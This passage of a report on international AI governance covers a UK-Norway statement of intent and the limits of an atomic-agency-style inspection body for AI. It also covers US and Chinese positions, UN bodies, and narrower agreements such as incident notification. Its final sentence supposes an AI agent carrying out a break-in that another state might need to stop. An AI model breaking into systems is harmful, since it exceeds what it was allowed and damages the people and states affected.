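Governments also make bilateral agreements. On 12 November, three days after the Paris signing, the British and Norwegian ministers responsible for AI signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They "committed to explore" cooperation in six areas: computing infrastructure, defence, AI security, international governance, research policy, and combining AI with technologies such as quantum computing and biotechnology.

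Under the part most relevant to frontier models, AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. This would let Norway learn from a much more experienced institute without committing many resources.

The ministers state that the document "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law", and that cooperation depends on each country's policies and available money. Norway therefore cannot demand a test report, and Britain can stop sharing at any time. Britain could hardly have promised more about frontier models, because its access to unreleased ones depends on the companies' consent. Statements like this are still useful for routine work, since officials can start without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty.

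### An atomic energy agency for AI

Supporters of an international body for AI often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. The agency's inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept these inspections, and the treaty supports their access to civilian nuclear technology. Many middle powers would like a similar bargain for AI, in which they accept common rules in exchange for reliable access to good models.

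Inspectors of AI would have no close equivalent of plutonium, which is hard to make, gives off radiation and cannot be copied. The weights of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fit on a single drive. A country could show inspectors that it had deleted one copy while keeping another.

The best available way to check compliance with shared rules is to count the chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide. But the same chips can be used to train a new model or run an existing one for customers, so inspectors would also need trustworthy records of what the chips had computed. Companies would worry that those records revealed their methods.

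Inspectors could also test the models themselves, but they would need proof that the model on the test machine was the one the company used. They would have to update their thresholds often, because the compute needed for a given level of ability falls as programming methods improve, as DeepSeek-V3 showed. Such improvements don't change the amount of plutonium that the atomic agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb, which is 8 kilograms.

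A bigger problem is which countries the body would inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and did not open their military programmes to compulsory inspection. A similar arrangement for AI would probably exempt the United States and China, which have about 90% of the computing power the UN panel counted. The inspectors would then spend their time in countries with no frontier developers.

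The United States and China have reasons to reach some agreement. Neither wants terrorists to make a pathogen with a model's help, and each would like to know how close the other is to a dangerous breakthrough. Washington and Moscow cooperated on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War because both wanted fewer nuclear powers. Belfield's paper on frontier regulation adds a material incentive. Under its proposal, an agency would certify countries' rules, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. That might appeal to China, which wants more of those chips, but Washington would have to give up some of its freedom to deny them. Because it leads in AI, the United States would also have more secrets to lose in an inspection.

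The American government has rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, as Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported. The United States sent only working-level representatives to the Geneva meeting in July, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. This is consistent with its domestic policy, under which review of new models is officially voluntary.

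China's stated position is more supportive of international governance. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and equal attention to development and security. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai, and Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. Chinese officials describe it as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation, which is a much smaller commitment than allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. China updated its own voluntary safety framework on 14 September, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026).

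The UN already has two AI bodies to build on, but neither can inspect anything. The scientific panel has 40 members and a three-year mandate, and its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. The Geneva meeting of all 193 member states has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly could set up a new body despite American or Chinese objections, but it could not make either country admit inspectors.

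Narrower agreements are more likely. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council that states start with rules everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most countries have already renounced such weapons under a convention that took effect in 1975, so they would give up little by agreeing. But that convention has no inspectors, and a ban on using AI to develop the weapons would be just as hard to check.

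An agreement to notify other states of serious incidents would need no inspections. It would serve both powers, because each could quickly tell the other that an AI agent's break-in was an accident and explain how to stop it.
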